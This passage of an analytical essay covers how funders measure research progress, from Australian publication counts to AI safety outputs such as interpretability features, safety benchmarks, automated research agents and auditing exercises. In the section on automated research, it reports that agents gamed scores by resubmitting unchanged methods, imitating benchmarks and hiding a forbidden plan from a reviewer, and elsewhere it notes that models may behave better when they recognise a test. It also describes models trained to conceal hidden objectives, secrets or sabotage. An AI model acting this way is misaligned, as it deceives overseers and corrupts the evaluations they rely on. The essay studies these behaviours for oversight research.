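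Butler's figures on where the papers appeared are better timed. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, she sorted journals into four groups by prestige. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of papers by Australian academics doubled in the lowest group and rose by 50 percent in the next, but by only 20 percent in the top two. If the groups had started with equal numbers of papers, the top two groups' share would have fallen from 50 to 41 percent.

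Even so, Australian researchers published more papers in good journals than before, so the total rose although the average fell. In the multitask example, value fell because the team stopped doing the more valuable work. Butler's figures show no such loss, unless papers in good journals were getting worse or researchers were neglecting something else, such as teaching.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) disputed the decline itself in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*. They repeated the analysis with longer time series and found that Australia had increased both its share of papers and their quality. Even after reconstructing Butler's data, they found little evidence of the decline she reported. They concluded that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, examined how the two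 analyses could have reached opposite conclusions.

Van den Besselaar and colleagues have a good case against using Australia as a cautionary tale, but they go too far in concluding that the formula raised quality. Quality could have risen for many other reasons after the formula was introduced, and one country's history is not enough to isolate the formula's effect.

In 2005 Norway introduced a formula that took some account of the quality of publications as well as their number. Schneider and colleagues compared the two countries and argued that the Norwegian system worked better, but a published comment, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), argued that their own evidence contradicted this.

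Butler and her critics agree that Australia's share of publications grew, but they disagree about quality. Neither side had a group of similar universities that the government had funded in different ways, so they could not settle the question.

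## Countable outputs in AI safety research

A directed AI safety program could count papers, as Australia did for its universities, but it could also count other outputs. Interpretability researchers report how many features they have found in AI systems, other researchers report scores on safety tests, and AI agents have begun to produce research. No large funder seems to pay for any of these by the unit, so there is little evidence yet on how such rewards would affect the field. There is more evidence on the gap between each count and what it is meant to measure.

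### Features inside a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts text. Each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain these numbers in human terms, partly because they hope to detect deception that isn't apparent from a model's answers. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. The *superposition hypothesis* is that this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once.

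A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rebuilds a list of activations **x** as a sum of learned directions:

**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is active. Training minimizes the error in rebuilding **x** plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers call the learned directions *features* and hope that each matches one concept, such as legal language.

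In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 and reported millions of features. But researchers choose the number of features before training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 times as many features as each layer had activations, which gave 73,728 features for one model and 131,072 for another. Using 64 times as many would have doubled the count without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of the models.

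Researchers therefore also score the features' quality. In the most common method, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. The language model then tries to pick out which new passages activate the feature, using only the description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features beat simpler alternatives on an automatic score of this general kind.

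*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high automated interpretability score shows that researchers have found something a model learned. The researchers took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) and replaced those parameters with random values. A randomized model has learned nothing, so its features cannot reflect learned concepts. Yet in many settings, sparse autoencoders trained on randomized models scored about as well as those trained on the original models. In a control where the model received a different input for the same word each time it appeared, scores fell nearly to chance.

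The likely reason is that many features of the randomized models responded to just one word or a few. Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. In the real models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts, but this did not raise their scores. Heap and colleagues recommend treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient, and always running the randomized comparison. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

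Korznikov and colleagues instead built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs they tested reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, largely the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 percent.

They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These versions did almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures, scoring 0.87 on interpretability, for example, compared with 0.90. This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it sounds, because one of the partly random versions could still adjust its directions as long as they stayed fairly close to where they started. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that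 leaves plenty of room to learn.

### Whether the features helped with a practical task

Better scores would matter less if the features were clearly useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of their usefulness. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make something possible that was hard before.

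The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The standard tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,900 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

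The team did find one practical use for the features, which quickly exposed flaws in its data, such as harmless requests that were formatted differently from harmful ones. However, the team thought it could probably have found these flaws by simpler means, and it decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results across a wider set of classification tasks. Two researchers worked on both projects, so the findings are not fully independent, but neither group was hostile to the method. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the second project, acknowledges that the researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform simpler methods. Promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong, simple baseline for comparison.

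Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that detecting harmful requests was a poor test. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better classifier, because an ordinary probe can use all the same information. He thought features were more promising where researchers lack the data to train a probe. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used features to stop a model from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, without any examples labeled by gender. But it later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well.

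*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes a related defense, arguing that a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody thought of, whereas a probe can only look for a concept somebody has already named. The paper surveys recent successes of this kind. Neel Nanda, who worked on both negative studies, agreed that most of the good applications were in discovery, but was unsure whether this justified making the method central to the field.

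Some newer work tries to make the language model itself easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a few neurons in each group can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.67 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers also inspected 20 neurons by hand. But both models were trained, and answering Heap and colleagues' question would require testing an untrained sparse model.

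The number of features is therefore a nearly useless measure of progress. The automatic score is better but easy to misread. Marks is probably right that one classification task could not establish the value of the whole method, but the DeepMind team learned more from that task about what features were useful for than they could have learned by finding many more features.

### Safety benchmarks and their scores

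A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program could count the benchmarks its researchers publish or track models' scores on them. The scores are supposed to show how safely a model would behave in use.

An early objection was that safety scores might mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 75 between two models, and the second model's greater ability alone would predict 73. At most 2 of the 15 points could then be due to safety research. The other 13 may be real improvements, since a model that knows more also makes fewer false statements, but they would have happened without safety research.

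*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues, examines whether language model benchmarks in general measure what they are supposed to, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 benchmarks in detail. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether one model was really better than another. About 27 percent included test items chosen for convenience.

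Later reviews of safety benchmarks found similar weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, of which 170 tested only for well-understood risks and just two tested for entirely unforeseen behavior. About 79 percent relied mainly on a pass rate, which treats a rude answer and a dangerous one as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

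Yu and colleagues also show that a pass rate can be misleading when some requests are much more common than others. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, and data from real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four results they print do not follow from their formula, so the last column here gives recalculated values.

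| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |
| Hate or toxic language | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the estimated number of unrefused requests differs by a factor of about 800. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, while sexual content has the most estimated unrefused requests. Neither column accounts for severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could easily matter more than a thousand about sex. The estimate also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test questions.

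Adding more benchmarks does not produce a clearer picture either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 40 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code. Only two of the 40 date from 2023. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and measured how well the four rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25, and these four had a W of 0.10.

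This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety scores just track ability. If they all did, the more capable models would have ranked at the top or the bottom on every benchmark. Perhaps agent benchmarks differ from the older ones, or the twelve models were too similar in ability for the link to show. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the four benchmarks is wrong, since they test for different risks, and a model can be good at refusing criminals but easy to trick. But a program that reported one average safety score would be combining largely unrelated measurements.

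### Papers and whether anyone checks them

Safety papers have multiplied even faster than safety benchmarks. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, while the conferences grew about threefold.

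The total is a poor guide to what the papers cover. Interpretability, alignment training (training models to behave as their developers intend) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming by AI systems, methods for controlling untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These topics concern some of the dangers that people most often cite as the reason for the field. Nearly 94 percent relied on automated metrics, and 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems.

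The pattern resembles the PSI's shortage of membrane proteins, and the cause may be partly the same. A researcher can test a new jailbreak in an afternoon, but nobody has a quick test for scheming. But Silva and Oduro's figures probably exaggerate the gap, because much work on scheming and control appears in company reports and online posts that are never submitted to a conference. Silva and Oduro also wrote their paper to argue that safety research neglects racism. They used a narrow definition of safety and assigned each paper in their sample a single main topic based on its title and abstract. The first language model's judgments of whether safety was central to a paper agreed only moderately with a second model's.

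A paper should report a finding that other people can rely on, but there is much less data on how often safety papers do this than on how many are published. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI and that researchers have little incentive to try to break published results. It argues that safety research needs a stricter standard, with hostile replication as the default. Nobody seems to have published a replication rate for safety papers, so the share that would replicate is unknown.

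AI systems may eventually make replication take little effort. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that an agent called Faraday reproduced claims from a number of papers but failed on several that the researchers were confident were sound. For now, a failed replication by such an agent could mean either that the paper is wrong or that the agent made a mistake.

The DeepMind team's negative results are a good example of what a count of papers leaves out. The team published them as an informal post because it did not think they would make a good paper. The post explained why a leading laboratory had changed its research priorities, which is more than most papers do.

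### Research by AI agents

Counting research results becomes even riskier when AI agents can produce them almost without limit. The clearest evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

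Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

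(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 90 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore could not succeed by working only on the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

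The top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. These results are encouraging because the agents had not optimized for any of those tests.

The comparison with people is weaker, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities.

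In another experiment, agents based on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released. But the agents had been optimizing for the audit itself, so this score is less convincing than the ones on hidden tests.

Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported was among the 39. But the monitor was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots, so 2.4 percent is best read as a minimum.

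### When checking costs more than producing

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer time for training. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or roughly $6 for each of 150 methods. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, and a single idea could cost up to $1,200.

If an expert on the same pay needed four hours to check one method properly, each check would cost $600, about a hundred times as much as producing the method. Checking all 1,601 would take more than three years of full-time work. The four-hour figure is invented, but reading the code, rerunning the training and looking for side effects could easily take that long.

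Making research easier to produce does not necessarily lower its average quality. Suppose 2 percent of proposed methods work, an automatic test passes 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, and experts can check 50 methods a year.

| Methods proposed | Pass the test and work | Pass the test but don't work | Share of passing methods that experts can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2 | about 5 | all |
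| 10,000 | 180 | 490 | 7% |

In both cases, about a quarter of the methods that pass the test actually work. The experts can find out which ones when there are 100 proposals, but with 10,000 they can confirm at most 50 methods a year, so the program has to leave most of the promising ones unused or use them without knowing whether they work. A count of methods that passed the test would still have risen a hundredfold.

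The share of outputs that really work could also fall. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training AI agents to produce research that people approve of will remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. They also expect agents to make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for.

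They are especially worried about how people will combine large numbers of results. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in 10 billion. But if all ten use the same kind of test, and there is a 5 percent chance that the test cannot detect the problem, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5 percent. Adding another thousand studies of the same kind would not bring it below 5 percent. Agents that are copies of one model are likely to share assumptions in this way.

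Chen and colleagues largely accept this argument, and chose problems with established benchmarks partly because of it. Their results show that agents can make progress where a good measure already exists, but not that agents can decide what to measure or judge what a body of evidence implies about a new model. Bowkis and colleagues consider those the dangerous tasks to automate. Better automatic checks would help with both production and judgment, but only if they fail in different ways from the agents they check.

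### What volume is good for

The PSI's defenders could point to its methods and to the later use of its structures, and a defender of volume in AI safety has similar examples. Chen and colleagues took most of their tests from benchmarks that other researchers had already published for problems such as deception and jailbreaks. When their agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Several imperfect benchmarks for the same problem turned out to be valuable, and the experiment would have been harder if a funder had insisted on a single excellent one.

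The large number of features and papers also made it possible to criticize sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues built on public models and open scoring software, and Korznikov and colleagues compared several published designs. Researchers would have taken longer to find the flaws if there had been only three papers on the subject. Writing papers also trains people. All 28 researchers whom Chen and colleagues recruited had published on at least one of the ten problems.

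This is a good argument for funding a variety of work and sharing the tools, but a weaker one for rewarding the number of outputs. As with the archive that trained AlphaFold, people easily remember the benchmarks that proved useful, and nobody lists the ones that were never used. Novelty isn't a reliable guide to which work will be useful either. When Chen and colleagues made their agents propose more original methods, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy.

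### Where the comparison with proteins breaks down

A correctly solved protein structure stays correct, so a biologist can still rely on one from 2003, even though AlphaFold made many of the PSI's structures less useful. A safety result, by contrast, usually describes a particular model, and it may not hold for the next one. Developers replace their models every few months.

This changes what a running total of results means. Suppose researchers produce 100 sound results for each generation of models, and a fixed share of all earlier results still holds each time a new generation appears.

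| Share that carries over each time | Results produced after 10 generations | Results that hold for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 651 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 |

If half the results carry over, the number of valid results never exceeds 200, however long the program runs, even though the total keeps rising. The PSI had trouble estimating how much work remained, but the structures it had already solved stayed solved.

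The share is unknown and surely differs between kinds of work. Chen and colleagues' methods held up on models a few times larger, which is a good sign. They also searched successfully on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but those were new searches and do not show that existing methods carry over. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, which most commercial models go through. Heap and colleagues found that an automatic score separated real models from randomized ones fairly well when the models were small but less well when they were large, so a researcher who had validated it on a small model would have trusted it too much on a large one. Tools, and knowledge of which methods fail, probably last longer than findings about one model's behavior.

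AI models, unlike proteins, can also react to being studied. Developers can train a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

Mistakes are also more dangerous in AI safety. If a PSI center solved the structure of a protein that no biologist cared about, the public lost perhaps $100,000. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences can tolerate errors because later work corrects them, but that a developer who wrongly believes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

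## How a directed safety program could measure its progress

In PSI-2, a center could start work on most proteins without anyone specifying which biologist would use the structure or for what purpose. The choice of proteins improved in PSI:Biology, when biologists began proposing proteins relevant to their own questions. A directed safety program could specify from the start who would use the result of each piece of work and which decision it should inform.

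One likely user is the group at an AI company that decides whether to release a new model. Before paying for a new safety test, the program could ask that group what result would make it delay a release. If no result would, the test may still be good science, but it needs a different user.

This takes time, and it rules out work whose users nobody can identify yet. Teams can also game it by finding a friendly user who will endorse anything. Gaming it is harder if the user must write down in advance which result would be decisive and the program later checks what the user did.

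### Choosing the problems

The PSI's list of possible targets kept growing, so nobody could say how much of the job was done. The Structural Genomics Consortium instead worked through a list it had agreed on with its funders. A safety program might agree on 20 questions, such as whether auditors can tell that a model is hiding a goal, and later report that it had answered six.

Some questions will stop mattering as developers replace their models, so the program would have to revise the list, perhaps every year. It should publish the questions it removes, because dropping the ones it has failed to answer is an easy way to improve its score. It could also improve its score easily by splitting one easy question into five.

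Teams also need a reason to attempt hard problems. At a PSI center, attempting them would have lowered the structure count. Value is a better basis for extra credit than difficulty. Ten times the credit for a eukaryotic structure would only have offset the tenfold gap in success rates at Montelione's center, so the center would still have had no reason to prefer the proteins biologists needed. Credit based on how much biologists valued a structure could have given the center a reason to choose those proteins.

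When nobody can estimate value well enough, the program can create a separate budget for hard problems. The PSI's advisers proposed this for membrane proteins in the January 2009 recommendations that NIGMS published. They expected breakthroughs to come from combining close knowledge of what each protein does with methods quite different from the high-volume ones. A separate budget makes failure harder to judge, since a team can always blame the problem's difficulty. Teams also have a reason to exaggerate how hard or important their problem is, so somebody else should rate the problems before teams apply.

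Users should help with those ratings and sit on the committee that picks the problems. The PSI's committee had no cell biologists or geneticists. The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has an adviser with ties to OpenAI, a likely user. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, on the project's advisory board. OpenAI is also contributing £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

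AI companies know which tests they could run before a release, but they also have an interest in tests that their models pass. A committee should therefore include users without that interest, such as regulators and independent auditors, and publish its members' ties.

### Auditing exercises

Once a program has identified who will use its work and which decision the work should inform, it needs to find out whether the work helps. The best-developed method for this in AI safety is the auditing exercise. One group trains a model to have a fault, and a second group tries to find the fault without being told what it is. Comparing the success of auditors who have a new tool with that of auditors who don't shows how much the tool helps.

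In the best-known auditing exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that grades answers during training, and to conceal this aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

That shows auditors can succeed, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that the exercise is also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again and there are few experts to recruit.

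Anthropic therefore gave the same exercise to AI agents, which can start over as often as researchers like. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to finding the goal. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same exercise it used for testing, and warned that the results might not be representative.

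Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favoring Russia's interests. They trained each behavior into models using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the model's behavior and succeeded if any was right.

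| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send the model unusual inputs and read its responses. Sparse autoencoders, which had produced many countable features, gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models toward honesty did harm because they often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those reports.

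The averages hide large differences between models. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or change the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. In models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A funder who saw only the first group's results would have concluded that the internal tools work.

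An auditor allowed ten guesses can also be wrong nine times and still succeed, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often an audit raises a false alarm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models partly for this reason. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. But this was an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

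*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses another kind of control. A small auditor model had to identify a secret that a larger model had been trained to hide. The auditor succeeded more often when it was given information from interpretability tools applied to the larger model, but not when that information came from the same model before it was trained on the secret. The improvement therefore came from information about the secret and not just from the extra text.

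### Planted and natural faults

A tool that finds planted faults may miss faults that arise on their own, which are the ones a company needs to find. One reason is that the method of planting a fault can make it easy to detect.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 small models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

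How easily the interpretability tools found a quirk still depended strongly on how the researchers had trained it in. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. Mixing them in is closer to how a natural fault would arise, so the usual exercises probably make the tools look more effective than they are.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested tools directly on natural behavior. An AI investigator looked through a model's answers for anything unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model was asked about a short piece of code that generates random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts,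 so the names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit and asked it whether the edit would change the behavior. They repeated this with each of three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped in planted-fault exercises. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, and this held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

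Training a narrow fault into a model tends to leave unusual traces, and an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is more often in the prompt itself. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behavior but almost never the link between them. One tool's output included the link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

This is the strongest evidence against relying on planted faults alone, but it has limits. Anyone with access to the model could try the edit, so the agent's task was a stand-in for harder questions that nobody can check that way. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change the model's internal activity, because using them could come close to running the experiment.

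Some methods do seem to work on natural faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected behavior by retraining a small part of a model on blatant examples of it. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn it faster than one that does not.

A test of this approach used a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The ordinary test prompts did not reveal this behavior, but other researchers had used a very large search to find prompts that trigger it. Training 5 percent of the adjustable parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of training all of them. For two behaviors that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it produced none of the effect.

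Auditors can use this method only to test for behaviors they already suspect, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. But the experiment shows where a program could get natural faults with known answers. The program could pay for slow, expensive searches of existing models, keep the findings secret, and then test whether auditors with a new tool can find the same faults quickly.

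A fair exercise would therefore include some models with planted faults, some with natural faults and some with no known fault. Independent researchers should plant the faults in several ways and use new faults each time. Otherwise a team could choose a planting method that suits its tool, or tune the tool to faults it has already seen.

### Getting the results into use

AuditBench also shows that an agent may not benefit from a good technique. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it ignored the technique in two-thirds of its investigations and did no better than with plain chat. It reached the 58 percent success rate only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it. In another case, the model under investigation faked solutions to programming problems. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of such problems, a direct clue, but the agent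 didn't work out what they meant.

Many of the PSI's structures probably had the same problem, and the program was late in helping biologists use them. A safety program should pay for documentation, support and user testing from its first year. Some of that money will go to tools that turn out to be useless. Teams can also inflate the usual signs of success, such as downloads. Watching a few outsiders try to use a tool takes longer than counting downloads, but the results are harder to fake.

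The program should also judge the development of methods separately from their use at scale. Under the PSI's count of structures, a center got no direct credit for a method that other laboratories adopted. In AI safety, a team that builds a better way to run audits should not have to compete on the number of audits it completes.

The best evidence for a method is that other groups choose it when they have alternatives. Funding methods work separately from audits has a drawback, because the PSI's centers improved their methods by trying them on thousands of proteins. Methods teams could stop hearing about the everyday problems auditors face, or produce small variations that look original but help nobody. Regular access to real audits would reduce the first risk.

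### Reviewing the goals before the main spending

The 2007 panel questioned the PSI's goals after the program had spent about $500 million. Reviewers could have asked the same questions before PSI-2, since the pilot centers had already produced plenty of structures to judge. Their review would have been most useful with a stopping rule, agreed in advance, that set out what NIGMS would do if biologists were not using the structures.

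The British program Safeguarded AI recently stopped its largest planned grant before spending the money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, started the program in 2024 to show that AI could run safety-critical systems, such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the program's budget at £59 million.

ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a grant of £18 million, almost a third of that budget, to one organization to develop the machine learning. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Applications for the main grant were due on October 1, 2025, but ARIA never awarded it.

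The program's director at the time, David Dalrymple, described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. He told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so close to the deadline.

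Ammann, who now directs the program, adds in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs with AI. Ammann also reports that the original plan was to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. Such agreement had become less likely to come in time, so the program turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

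ARIA's small first phase made it easy to stop, and its managers were willing to admit that the plan was out of date. But the decision to stop came from a chance conversation, and a more stubborn director might have awarded the grant. At a scheduled review, the managers could have asked earlier whether somebody else would do the work anyway.

Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" by the end of 2027. These include verified systems that real users can compare with what they already have. Under the current call for cybersecurity projects, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of attackers will test each system they verify. ARIA also reserves the right to fund nobody in a given round, so its staff have no quota to fill.

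The attackers are a good safeguard against an obvious way to game the program. A proof covers only the properties and assumptions the team wrote down, so a team could prove something easy about a small component and report a success. Attackers can target whatever the proof left out. Ammann also expects the most important applications to come from other people after the program ends. That may be right, but no one can use those applications to judge the program in 2027.

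The Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. UK AISI says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* states the goals as two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. These goals can't be met by producing more papers, but they are too broad for a reviewer to judge which projects made progress, so each project needs a narrower test.

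A fixed term can also force a decision about whether to continue the work. Focused research organizations are nonprofit teams that usually have a few years to build one tool or data set, and they have to find new support for their work when the term ends. A fixed term is a reasonable default for a safety program too, though it doesn't show whether the program's goals were right.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Good researchers may leave a team that could lose its funding in a year, and preparing for a review takes time. Program leaders can set the threshold so low that they can't fail, or invite reviewers who depend on the program. The funder should choose the reviewers and publish the rule for ending funding before the first results arrive. For example, it could stop funding a tool if auditors do no better with it than without it after two years, or if commercial models can already do the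 same job.

### Two teams and two scoreboards

Suppose a program has $30 million for three years and wants better tools for the people who decide whether to release AI models. It gives Team A and Team B $12 million each and keeps $6 million for other research. Each year, auditors examine 40 models that have hidden faults, without using a new tool. Different auditors then examine the same models using the one tool that each team nominated in advance. All the numbers are invented.

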